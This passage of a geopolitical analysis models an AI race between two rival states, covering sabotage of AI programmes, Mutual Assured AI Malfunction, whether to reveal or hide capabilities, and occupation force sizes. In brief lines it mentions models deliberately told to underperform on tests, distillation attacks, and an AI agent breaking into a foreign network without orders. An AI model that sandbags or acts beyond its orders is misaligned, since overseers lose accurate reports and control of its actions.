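new lead = old lead + d − r

Delaying B by three months would extend A's lead from six months to nine. If B retaliated and delayed A by three months, the lead would return to six months, and the two states would be closer to war. B also has a reason to attack, because delaying A by six months would let B catch up without improving its own AI.

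The delay that matters is how much later B catches up with A. This can be much shorter than the time B's computers are out of action, because an attack may make B try harder. Suppose B has six months of work left, loses three months to an attack and then works 50 per cent faster. It catches up after seven months instead of six, so A gains only one month. If B works twice as fast, A gains nothing.

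### Four ways to slow a rival

The delays in the table are rough judgements.

| Action | Likely delay | Can the rival detect it? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of supplies, such as chips | Small at first, possibly years in the end | Yes, at once | Low unless the rival becomes desperate |
| Covert sabotage | Weeks to months | Perhaps not for months | Moderate, and higher if the rival traces it |
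| Open attack on data centres or chip factories | Months to years | Yes, at once | Very high between nuclear powers |
| Negotiated limits | As long as both sides comply | Yes, though cheating may be hard to see | Lowest |

Denial works slowly because the rival can keep using the chips it already has. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* still put China only about six months behind in 2025. Nobody knows how close China would have come without the controls, so they may have slowed it. But a new export ban is unlikely to add much to A's lead within six months.

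Sabotage involves a trade-off between damage and secrecy. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, while attacks subtle enough to hide may do less damage. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden attacks are also dangerous because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

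An equal pause would delay both programmes and leave A's lead at six months, so A would accept one only to avoid something worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how supporters of an AI race see the choice. Each state scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

That result changes if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose the risk of losing control of the AI takes two points off the score of any state that races. Racing alone then scores 2, less than the 3 for joint restraint, and racing against a racer scores 0, no better than holding back. Root (2026) also concludes, from a series of game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. But both governments would have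 to believe in the danger, and each would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel thought would produce plutonium for bombs. The raid succeeded militarily, but its effect on Iraq's nuclear ambitions is much less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Dan Reiter reports in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Iraq's nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 after the raid.

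After Israel destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, Iraq switched to enriching uranium without their knowledge. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that this route was harder and slower, so the raid did delay Iraq. But ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, and it took the Gulf War and years of inspections to end the programme.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. It may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated that the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, although other experts doubted this because Iran's production had recovered. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's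 ability to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks.

These estimates differ partly because they rest on different guesses about how Iran would have progressed without the operation. The officials also had an interest in the operation's success. A would have the same difficulty judging the effect of sabotaging B's AI. It might see that B's next model was late without knowing whether the sabotage or an ordinary engineering failure had delayed it.

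In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme. American bombers then hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a site at Isfahan. President Trump said the plants had been "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to the programme at a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

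Much of the uncertainty was over about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attacks Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so inspectors could no longer check where the uranium was. The strikes did not settle the conflict either, and the United States was at war with Iran the following spring.

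Preventive attacks sometimes work better than this. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But none of these targets had nuclear weapons, and most of the attackers were much stronger than their victims. B has nuclear weapons, and it has more factories than A, so the record probably overstates A's chances of causing a long delay without serious harm to itself.

### Weights, data centres and chips

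A trained AI model is even easier to move than enriched uranium. Its weights fit on a few storage drives, and B can keep copies in several cities, so B would still have the model if the data centre that produced it were destroyed. Centrifuges, by contrast, work only where they are installed, and Iran could not replace a broken one by making a copy.

B's computing power is also likely to be spread across many sites that do work other than training. If half of B's chips normally answer customers' questions and B lost the other half, it could move its training to the remaining chips. Its chatbots would stop, but its next model might arrive on time. Some training methods need thousands of chips close together, so the move might still delay B by several weeks.

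Other features make an AI programme easier to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. A government may centralise its AI project to improve security, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that extreme centralisation would make the project more vulnerable to a single military attack.

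How long the damage lasts depends mainly on the supply of new chips. Suppose B needs six more months of training, has no spare computing power and loses half its chips. The table shows the effect of different replacement rates.

| Chips B can replace each month, as a share of its original stock | Months to finish training | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| None | 12 | 6 |

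An attack on data centres would therefore do the most harm if combined with a cut in chip supplies. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block those supplies for months or years. But the leading chip factories are in Taiwan and serve both A's and B's laboratories, so damaging that supply chain would also delay A's own programme.

### A three-month and a twelve-month delay

The table applies the first section's timing sum to the software case and to the hardware case in which A needs 36 months and B needs 24. It assumes that B has no counter.

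| Delay to B | Cost of retaliation to A (months) | Software window (months) | Hardware window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 3 months | 0 | 9 | −3 |
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| 12 months | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 12 months | 18 | 0 | −12 |

Delaying B by three months would help A on the software route but would not be enough for A to win the contest to build drones. A twelve-month delay would let A build drones first, as long as B's retaliation delayed A by less than six months. B could still shorten A's lead by preparing its factories while it waited for a better model.

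Delaying B's AI also leaves in place any counters that do not depend on it. If software makers publish fixes, as in the cyber example, A's window against ordinary networks stays at two months whether B's next model is three or twelve months late.

The delays in the twelve-month rows are also the most likely to provoke retaliation. Covert sabotage might delay B by three months and leave it unsure whom to blame. A twelve-month delay would probably require an open attack or a long blockade of chips. B might then attack A's data centres, or respond outside AI with mines, missiles or nuclear threats, which the calculation in months does not include.

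### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the threat of sabotage to come mainly from the side that is behind. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, a rival sabotages the project before it succeeds. The first state expects this, so it holds back or negotiates.

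According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threatened steps could start with cyberattacks and escalate to destroying data centres or chip supplies. It adds that the threat alone might be enough to make countries police themselves.

MAIM works only if B can see roughly what A's project is doing, A's data centres are vulnerable, and both sides understand which steps would provoke an attack. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

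Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development offers no trigger for an attack as clear as an incoming missile. If A moves towards superintelligence in small steps, B may never find one that clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one step does stand out, which is when a huge fleet of AIs develops the next generation with no human researchers involved. They also argue that a red line can be useful without being precise, as when American generals do not specify which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response.

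But this red line concerns how A uses its computers, so satellite pictures of a data centre would not reveal when A had crossed it. B would need spies or inspectors, and enough time to respond. David Abecassis thinks automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before B could act. In reply to this criticism, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If B needs two months to notice and decide, MAIM could work only if the longer projections are right.

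B might also be too afraid of A's response to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who did the damage, because B's aim is to stop A's project. This is a fair answer to critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, but A might still guess who was responsible and hit back.

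A may continue its project even if the threat is believable. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that if A halts its project to avoid sabotage, it loses the project anyway, so it might as well continue. That understates the risk to A, since an attack could also destroy data centres worth billions of dollars and start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that A would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research even if B never attacked.

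The deepest disagreement is over whether AI projects should remain vulnerable to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also recommend a more resilient AI sector. In the sum that opened this section, A's resilience lowers r, the delay that B can impose on A. If A had spare data centres and a stock of chips, B would gain less by attacking, but B might also lose its last means of stopping A.

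### When the rival gains by striking first

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what happens if governments fail to agree on limits and overwhelmingly powerful AI proves feasible. In this scenario, the superpowers race until one achieves unchallengeable dominance, one facing defeat attacks while it still can, or people lose control of the AI. These outcomes depend on strong assumptions, above all that the winner's advantage would be overwhelming. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game in which the runners-up in such a race regularly turned to military conflict. Players risk much less than real leaders, so the game is better evidence that runners-up would be tempted to attack than of how often they would do so.

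B should attack only if what it gains is worth the added risk of war:

fall in the chance of domination × cost of domination > rise in the chance of war × cost of war

Suppose B's leaders think domination by A would be half as bad as a nuclear war, and that an attack on A's AI programme would raise the chance of such a war by 5 percentage points. The attack is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of domination by more than 10 points. A three-month delay that cuts it from 20 per cent to 15 would not justify an attack, but a twelve-month delay that cuts it to 5 would. The choice depends as much on B's beliefs as on A's real abilities, and Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than the technology itself.

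B's calculation changes again if it expects A to attack. In the table, each side's attack delays the other by three or twelve months, and the victim retaliates at full or half strength.

| Delay from a full attack | Victim's reply | B's lag if A strikes first (months) | B's lag if B strikes first (months) | B's gain from going first (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Full strength | 6 | 6 | 0 |
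| 3 months | Half strength | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 12 months | Full strength | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 months | Half strength | 12 | 0 | 12 |

If both sides can still retaliate in full after an attack, neither gains by striking first. The danger comes when a powerful attack would also weaken the victim's ability to retaliate. One side would then have a reason to strike even if it preferred peace, and the other, knowing this, would have a reason to strike sooner.

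Timing makes B's decision harder. After month 0, A has the model and can copy it, so an attack could reduce the number of copies A runs and delay the next model, but could not take the capability away. To prevent A from getting the capability, B would have to attack during training, when B knows least about what the model will be able to do. In another chapter of the same collection, Sarah Kreps considers this uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than AGI's arrival, and argues that faster, more visible progress might reduce the risk of miscalculation.

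Copying A's work may serve B better than waiting or attacking. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In the first section's example, B steals the model in month 2 and cuts A's lead to two months. To get the same result by sabotage, B would have to delay A by four months and avoid any retaliation that delayed its own programme. An attack might also lead A to tighten its security or cut off contact with B's researchers, which would make theft harder.

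## Showing or hiding the lead

If State A wants to use a secret weapon to threaten State B into giving up the island, it first has to convince B that the weapon exists and works. But once B is convinced, it can copy the weapon or prepare a defence against it. A therefore has to decide which parts of its lead to show and which to hide.

### When states reveal secret capabilities

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike tanks and most other weapons, may stop working once the enemy understands them. One example is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch with cyber and electronic attacks, which North Korea could defeat by fixing the weaknesses they exploit. Simply announcing such a capability does little good, because the enemy will probably suspect a bluff.

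Green and Long advise governments deciding whether to reveal a capability to ask whether it is unique and how easily a rival could counter it. The case for secrecy is strongest when the holder has no substitute and the rival could easily counter the capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It could have been very valuable in a war, but the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret.

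In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the Reagan administration chose to reveal intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. The intercepts were useful but not unique. Changing codes and procedures would also have been expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air-defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and they doubt that the rival can counter it. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) explains that earlier scholars focused mostly on crises and wars, when secrecy matters most. In a long rivalry, a display of strength can also attract allies.

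A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The deception may have helped, although countering stealth was hard anyway. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can make a rival waste money on defences against something it only half understands.

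Secrecy also causes problems inside a government. In classified American war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so they must trust that these will work. One wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. If A tells only a few officials about a new cyber capability, its commanders may spend much of the six-month lead without a plan for using it.

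### What disclosure costs

A software flaw is the easiest part of A's lead to lose, because it becomes useless once B repairs it. But AI may make individual flaws easier to replace. If A's model finds a new usable flaw every week, A can reveal one to prove its lead and keep the rest, although B would respond by checking its other systems more carefully.

A loses less by revealing a stronger general model, since B cannot match it just by knowing that it exists. But B learns that such a model is possible, and may then spend more on developing its own. If A also sells access, B's companies can train on the model's answers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published evidence in February 2026 of Chinese companies doing this on an industrial scale.

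B will soon see a drone factory in satellite pictures, so A gains little time by hiding it. A might as well invite B's officers to watch a test flight once the drones are ready.

A can compare the gain from showing a capability with the loss. Showing it is worthwhile if

coercive gain × chance that B believes A > months of window lost × value of a month

The coercive gain is what A can expect to win from a threat that B believes. Suppose the island is worth 100 points to A, and B would give it up one time in five if it believed A could take it. The coercive gain is then 20 points. Each month that B hasn't matched A's lead is worth another 5 points to A, because A could use the time to spy or fight. The chances and delays in the table are illustrative.

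| What A shows | Coercive gain | Chance that B believes A | Months of window lost | Net result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in B's radar network, with full details | 20 | 90% | 4 | −2 |
| The same flaw, without proof | 20 | 10% | 1 | −3 |
| The flaw's effect, with the method hidden | 20 | 60% | 2 | 2 |
| A stronger general model's test results | 5 | 80% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A drone factory and a test flight | 20 | 90% | 1 | 13 |

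If A reveals the flaw in full, it loses the whole four-month window estimated for guarded military networks in the cyber section. Even if B were certain to believe A, A would gain only as much as it lost. The general model has a low coercive gain because B cannot tell from good test results what A could do to it. The factory row is for drones that are nearly ready. If A showed B the plans in month 6, the drones would still be years away, and B, which has the larger industry, could start work on its own drones.

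The value of a month depends on what A intends to do. If A has no plan to fight and values a month at 1 point, revealing the flaw in full gains it 14 points. If A is about to land troops and values a month at 10 points, only the factory is worth showing. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, described a similar rule of revealing capabilities for deterrence and concealing them for an advantage in war. This calculation slightly overstates how much A loses by disclosing, since A would have less use for its window if B gave way.

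### What B can find out for itself

A may have trouble proving its lead even when it wants to. Developers compare models with standard tests called benchmarks, but they can inflate a model's score by training it on similar questions or reporting only its best attempt. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The version Meta released ranked far lower. A could also hide its lead by withholding a high score or telling the model to answer badly on tests.

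Released models can mislead B as well. If A's laboratory uses each model privately for four months before selling it, B's models will appear to be two months behind when they are really six.

American laboratories still disclosed a great deal in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while keeping it from most customers, and OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. Companies have reason to publicise their progress because they need customers and investors. These examples cannot show how much the laboratories kept secret, because a secret model would not be among them.

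People also leak information. For example, reporters learned that the NSA was using Mythos while the Pentagon was banning Anthropic's products. Builders, chip suppliers and electricity companies know roughly how large a laboratory's plans are, and a large data centre may use as much electricity as a city. B can also watch new data centres from space.

Observers can estimate how much computing A has from its chips and electricity use, but they can tell very little about how well A uses it. If A's researchers found a way to train a much better model on the same chips, satellite pictures would not show it. The number of companies involved also makes estimates harder. According to an analysis in The National Interest, as described by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, private firms developed more than 90 per cent of the leading models in 2025, and no single measure covers the models' performance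 and reliability.

B can therefore probably estimate A's lead in AI capability to within a few months, but it will know much less about how A's armed forces have used that lead. The press may report a new model on the day of its release, while a plan to use that model in an attack on B's radar stays secret until A carries it out.

### Promising not to use the lead

If A shows its strength too well, B may become frightened enough to attack A's AI programme. A could try to prevent this by reassuring B. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. The paper does not assume that AI would give the United States this ability, because even a rival's mistaken fear could be dangerous.

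They give two reasons for B to doubt A's promises. A's behaviour today, while other states can still restrain it, may be a poor guide to how it will act once it is much stronger. A's leaders may also change, or the same leaders may become more ambitious as domination becomes achievable.

Governments often show that they are sincere by making a sacrifice, but this works only if an insincere government would refuse to make the same one. Suppose a peaceful A would gain 50 points by avoiding an attack from B. An aggressive A would gain the same 50 points, plus another 200 from dominating B later. The aggressive A would therefore be willing to make any sacrifice that the peaceful A would make, so B could not tell them apart.

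A penalty for breaking the promise is better in principle. But A's voters might not punish their leaders for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might have little power over A by then. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a kind of deposit. A could keep many of its AI chips in a neutral country and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if A attacked. The deposit would have to be very large, because powerful AI might make A so rich that losing the chips would hardly matter. A might also take the chips back by force, although it would then have to attack two countries at once.

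A could go further and build models that refuse to help A violate another country's sovereignty. This would reassure B if it worked, but current models do not refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training. B would also have to be sure that A had no secret model without the restriction. The politics look just as difficult, because after its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would probably not accept a model that refused to help it threaten a rival.

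Some other proposals need no new technology. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Each is weak by itself. Special rules for AI weapons might even alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest's best argument for trying is that B does not have to be certain. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, B thought domination would be half as bad as nuclear war, and attacking would raise the chance of war by 5 percentage points. If the attack also cut the chance of A becoming able to dominate B by 20 points, it would be worthwhile only if B thought A was more than 50 per cent likely to use that power:

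20 × 50% × ½ = 5

If A's promises and new laws lowered B's estimate from 60 per cent to 40, B would do better to wait. The promises might also only need to last until B caught up.

A could promise not to threaten B's survival and still demand the island. The promise might even make B more likely to give in if it also eased B's fear of further demands.

### Misjudging the gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and its leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, though the United States was ahead throughout this period. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the intelligence agencies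 cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Khrushchev's bluff gained him some prestige, but it also strengthened the case for a large American missile force. In October 1961 the Kennedy administration publicly said the United States was far ahead. Historians consider the exposure of Soviet weakness one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. If B exaggerated its AI capabilities to deter A, A might likewise speed up. If A proved its superiority, that could push B into taking a risk.

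Governments underestimate rivals too. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949.

A could make a similar mistake about B. Suppose A plans a cyber attack and a landing for month 5, assuming that B won't have an equal model to use before month 7. If B secretly stole A's model in month 2, it could be ready to respond in kind by month 3. B might also overestimate A's lead, treating six months as 18, which would make an attack on A's programme seem more urgent.

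Regular talks might correct some of these errors. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent said one aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

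At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days earlier Washington had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's government had objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.

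The incident channel could be most useful when an AI agent breaks into a foreign network without orders. The victim might mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning, so it would need supporting evidence. The analysis in Al Bayan recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as an AI-enabled attack or a loss of control, and on which incidents a government must report at once.

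Shared tests could give A and B a common estimate of how far apart their released models are, but would not cover A's internal models or its secret military uses. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that inspections would be hard to agree on because civilian and military AI are often so similar that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies make military systems easy to recognise, for example by using distinct hardware. B could then check some of A's claims without seeing everything A had, though only for systems that A had marked honestly.

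## From military superiority to political control

If State A's threats fail, it may use force, and whether force succeeds depends on what A wants. A may want to take the island by defeating State B's garrison in battle, make B concede the island, replace B's government, or govern B's people itself. These aims usually get harder in that order. In the first three rows of the table, the stronger side achieved one aim but not the next.

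| Aim | Whose obedience it requires | Success | What did not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a battle | Nobody's | American and South Vietnamese forces defeated the Tet Offensive, 1968 | North Vietnam did not give up the war |
| Extract a concession | The enemy's leaders, once | Serbian forces left Kosovo, 1999 | Slobodan Milosevic stayed in power until Serbs removed him in 2000 |
| Replace a government | A new set of leaders | The Taliban lost Kabul, 2001 | The new government did not last and fell in 2021 |
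| Govern a population | Millions of people, every day | Western Germany and Japan, from 1945 | |

This order does not always hold. In the autumn of 2001, for example, the United States found it easier to overthrow the Taliban than to persuade them to hand over Osama bin Laden.

### Why bombing rarely wins a concession

Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, argues that air power succeeds when it attacks an enemy's military strategy, not its economy, people or leaders. His 2022 article *Hammer and Anvil* summarises the evidence from 40 air campaigns, from the First World War to the Gulf War of 1991. Punishment, which means hurting civilians until their leaders give in, rarely if ever worked. Killing or isolating the leaders rarely worked either. The most successful method was denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military plan will fail.

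American bombing in Vietnam was more effective against a conventional invasion than against an insurgency. From 1965 to 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam heavily without stopping the insurgency in the South. The bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians and did less economic damage, yet the North negotiated and halted its operations for several years. By then it had switched from guerrilla warfare to a conventional invasion, so the bombers could hit its massed troops and supply lines while the South Vietnamese army held the ground.

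Kosovo is the hardest case for this theory, because NATO bombed Serbia for 11 weeks and never invaded. Pape thinks Milosevic gave way because he feared an invasion by the more than 35,000 combat troops NATO had on Kosovo's borders. Others give more credit to the bombing. War on the Rocks calls Pape's account of strategic attack problematic, citing later scholarship on his cases and newer evidence of what air power can do.

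AI might make attacks on leaders more likely to succeed. The first month of American bombing in Afghanistan failed to kill the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and the United States might have found him with better intelligence. But A would still need a successor to B's leader who was willing to concede and strong enough to make B's army obey.

Denial is a realistic strategy for the island itself, because B defends it with regular forces that A can find and destroy. It would still be expensive, since Pape finds that even successful coercion tends to save little time or money compared with winning the war outright. B's nuclear weapons also limit how far A can press once B's leaders fear for their own survival.

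### What happened after governments fell

According to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), the United States needed only about 300 special forces soldiers on the ground, with air support and Afghan allies, to bring down the Taliban in 2001. Two years later, 15,000 American and allied soldiers were there to secure the country.

Pape describes a twenty-year American effort in Afghanistan that cost over a trillion dollars and ended when Afghan government troops deserted en masse. He thinks the crucial failure was that the United States never found or created a local army willing to fight mainly on its own. American air power was still overwhelming in 2021, but it had no effective partner on the ground.

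Iraq was closer to a stalemate. American-led forces took Baghdad within weeks in 2003, and the political system that replaced Saddam Hussein's still exists. But an insurgency and a civil war followed, and in June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities. The United States withdrew its troops from Vietnam in 1973, and its ally South Vietnam collapsed two years later.

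These three wars fit RAND's broader finding that foreign intervention can help a partner government avoid defeat but does not, on average, raise its chance of a decisive military victory, however many troops the intervening state sends. RAND also found that sending at least 1,000 soldiers roughly doubled the chance of a negotiated settlement.

One explanation is that the United States was fighting for limited aims and did not use all the force it had, so a more ruthless state might have done better. Another RAND study gives some reason to doubt this. It compared 30 insurgencies and found that repression could win phases of a campaign but generally did not bring long-term success.

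### Conquerors who made occupation pay

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues by contrast that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He examined Germany's occupations in the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe.

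Most people in an industrial country depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity, which an occupier can cut off, while a farmer in the mountains can survive without them. This may be why the two bodies of evidence differ, since many of the insurgencies in RAND's study took place in poor, rural countries. B is an industrial state, so A should take Liberman's cases seriously.

Occupied France shows both how much a conqueror can extract and how much local help it needs. By 1943 Germany was taking more than a third of France's national output. Yet in 1942 it had only about 3,000 of its own police there. French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in Paris over two days that July for the Germans to deport.

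French nationalism did not prevent this. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue that there was no wholesale resistance because some French politicians saw the defeat as a chance to beat their opponents at home, and because many people in 1940 expected Germany to win the war. A would find collaborators in B more easily if B were already divided and nobody expected A to leave.

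Neither German nor Soviet control was permanent. Germany held France for four years and lost it to an invading army. Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted more than four decades but collapsed within months in 1989, once Moscow was no longer willing to maintain it by force.

The most successful occupations by democracies, those of western Germany and Japan after 1945, took place under unusual conditions. Both countries had lost a total war and surrendered formally, so few people thought further fighting could change the result. Both had experienced officials and some history of elections. In Japan the Americans kept the emperor and governed through the existing ministries. Fear of the Soviet Union gave Germans and Japanese a reason to want American troops nearby, and American aid made cooperation more attractive. A landing on an island would create none of these conditions in B.

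### How many people an occupation needs

Military planners often use a rule of thumb of 20 security personnel, including local police, for every 1,000 inhabitants:

personnel needed = population ÷ 1,000 × 20

Writers usually credit the rule to James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, but his *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) gives a wide range and calls its cases "suggestive rather than definitive". The American police force in occupied Germany had 2.2 constables per 1,000 civilians. India used a force of 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab. Britain used about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in the 1950s and in Northern Ireland, where it maintained that level for more than 25 years.

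He later applied the ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 people to Iraq, as the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) recounts. Iraq's 25 million people would therefore require 500,000 troops. General Eric Shinseki, then the US Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the country would need several hundred thousand. The United States had about 150,000 there in the first months.

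The table assumes that the disputed island has 50,000 inhabitants. The last row is for a country with 1.4 billion people, about as many as China.

| Population | 2.2 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 | 40 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 110 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 25 million | 55,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| 1.4 billion | 3.1 million | 28 million | 56 million |

The column for 40 comes from Kneece's *Force Sizing For Stability Operations*, a statistical study of 41 counterinsurgency campaigns. It estimates a 50 per cent chance of success at 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 per cent chance at 40, so a force that meets the rule of 20 would have little better than an even chance. This is generous, because Kneece counts a campaign as a success if the government's side avoided military defeat, whatever happened politically. He also bases the ratio on the population of the area where the fighting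 took place, while most other studies use the whole country's. A high ratio does not guarantee success either, since Vietnam had the fifth-highest of the 41.

The Dupuy Institute prefers to compare the number of troops with the number of insurgents. In its 83 cases, a side with more than ten troops for each insurgent nearly always won. A might therefore need far fewer soldiers if hardly anyone in B took up arms, but it could not know before invading how many people would. The number of troops needed would also depend on A's methods. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that foreign forces relying on coercion need more troops per inhabitant than those trying to win people over.

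Soldiers also have to go home. If f is the fraction of an army deployed at any time, then

time between tours = length of tour × (1 ÷ f − 1)

If a third of an army is deployed at a time on six-month tours, each soldier gets 12 months at home between tours, much of it spent retraining. On this schedule, an army needs 1.5 million soldiers to keep 500,000 abroad, and 84 million to keep 28 million abroad. Quinlivan concluded in 1995 that many countries were too big for outside forces to stabilise.

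An occupier can recruit local people to fill most of the posts. At the height of the American surge in Iraq, the combined force reached 20 per 1,000 residents only because Iraqi troops made up a large part of it. But local recruits may desert, as they did in Afghanistan, or pass information to the other side.

### What AI could take over

AI could already do some of this work. Occupying armies have always been short of people who speak the local language and can identify the locals. A's model could translate at every checkpoint, read captured files, match faces to identity cards and track suspects through phone and camera records. It could also issue permits, calculate taxes and distribute rations. If it did half of the work, A would need 14 million people instead of 28 million to occupy a country of 1.4 billion.

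East Germany's surveillance state is a reason not to expect much larger savings in personnel. In 1989 the country's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers for 16 million people. That is about 16 per 1,000, close to the occupation rule, without counting ordinary police and soldiers.

China has far better technology but still relies on many people for surveillance. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei estimates that roughly 1 per cent of China's population act as informants, and argues that their organised work matters more than the cameras.

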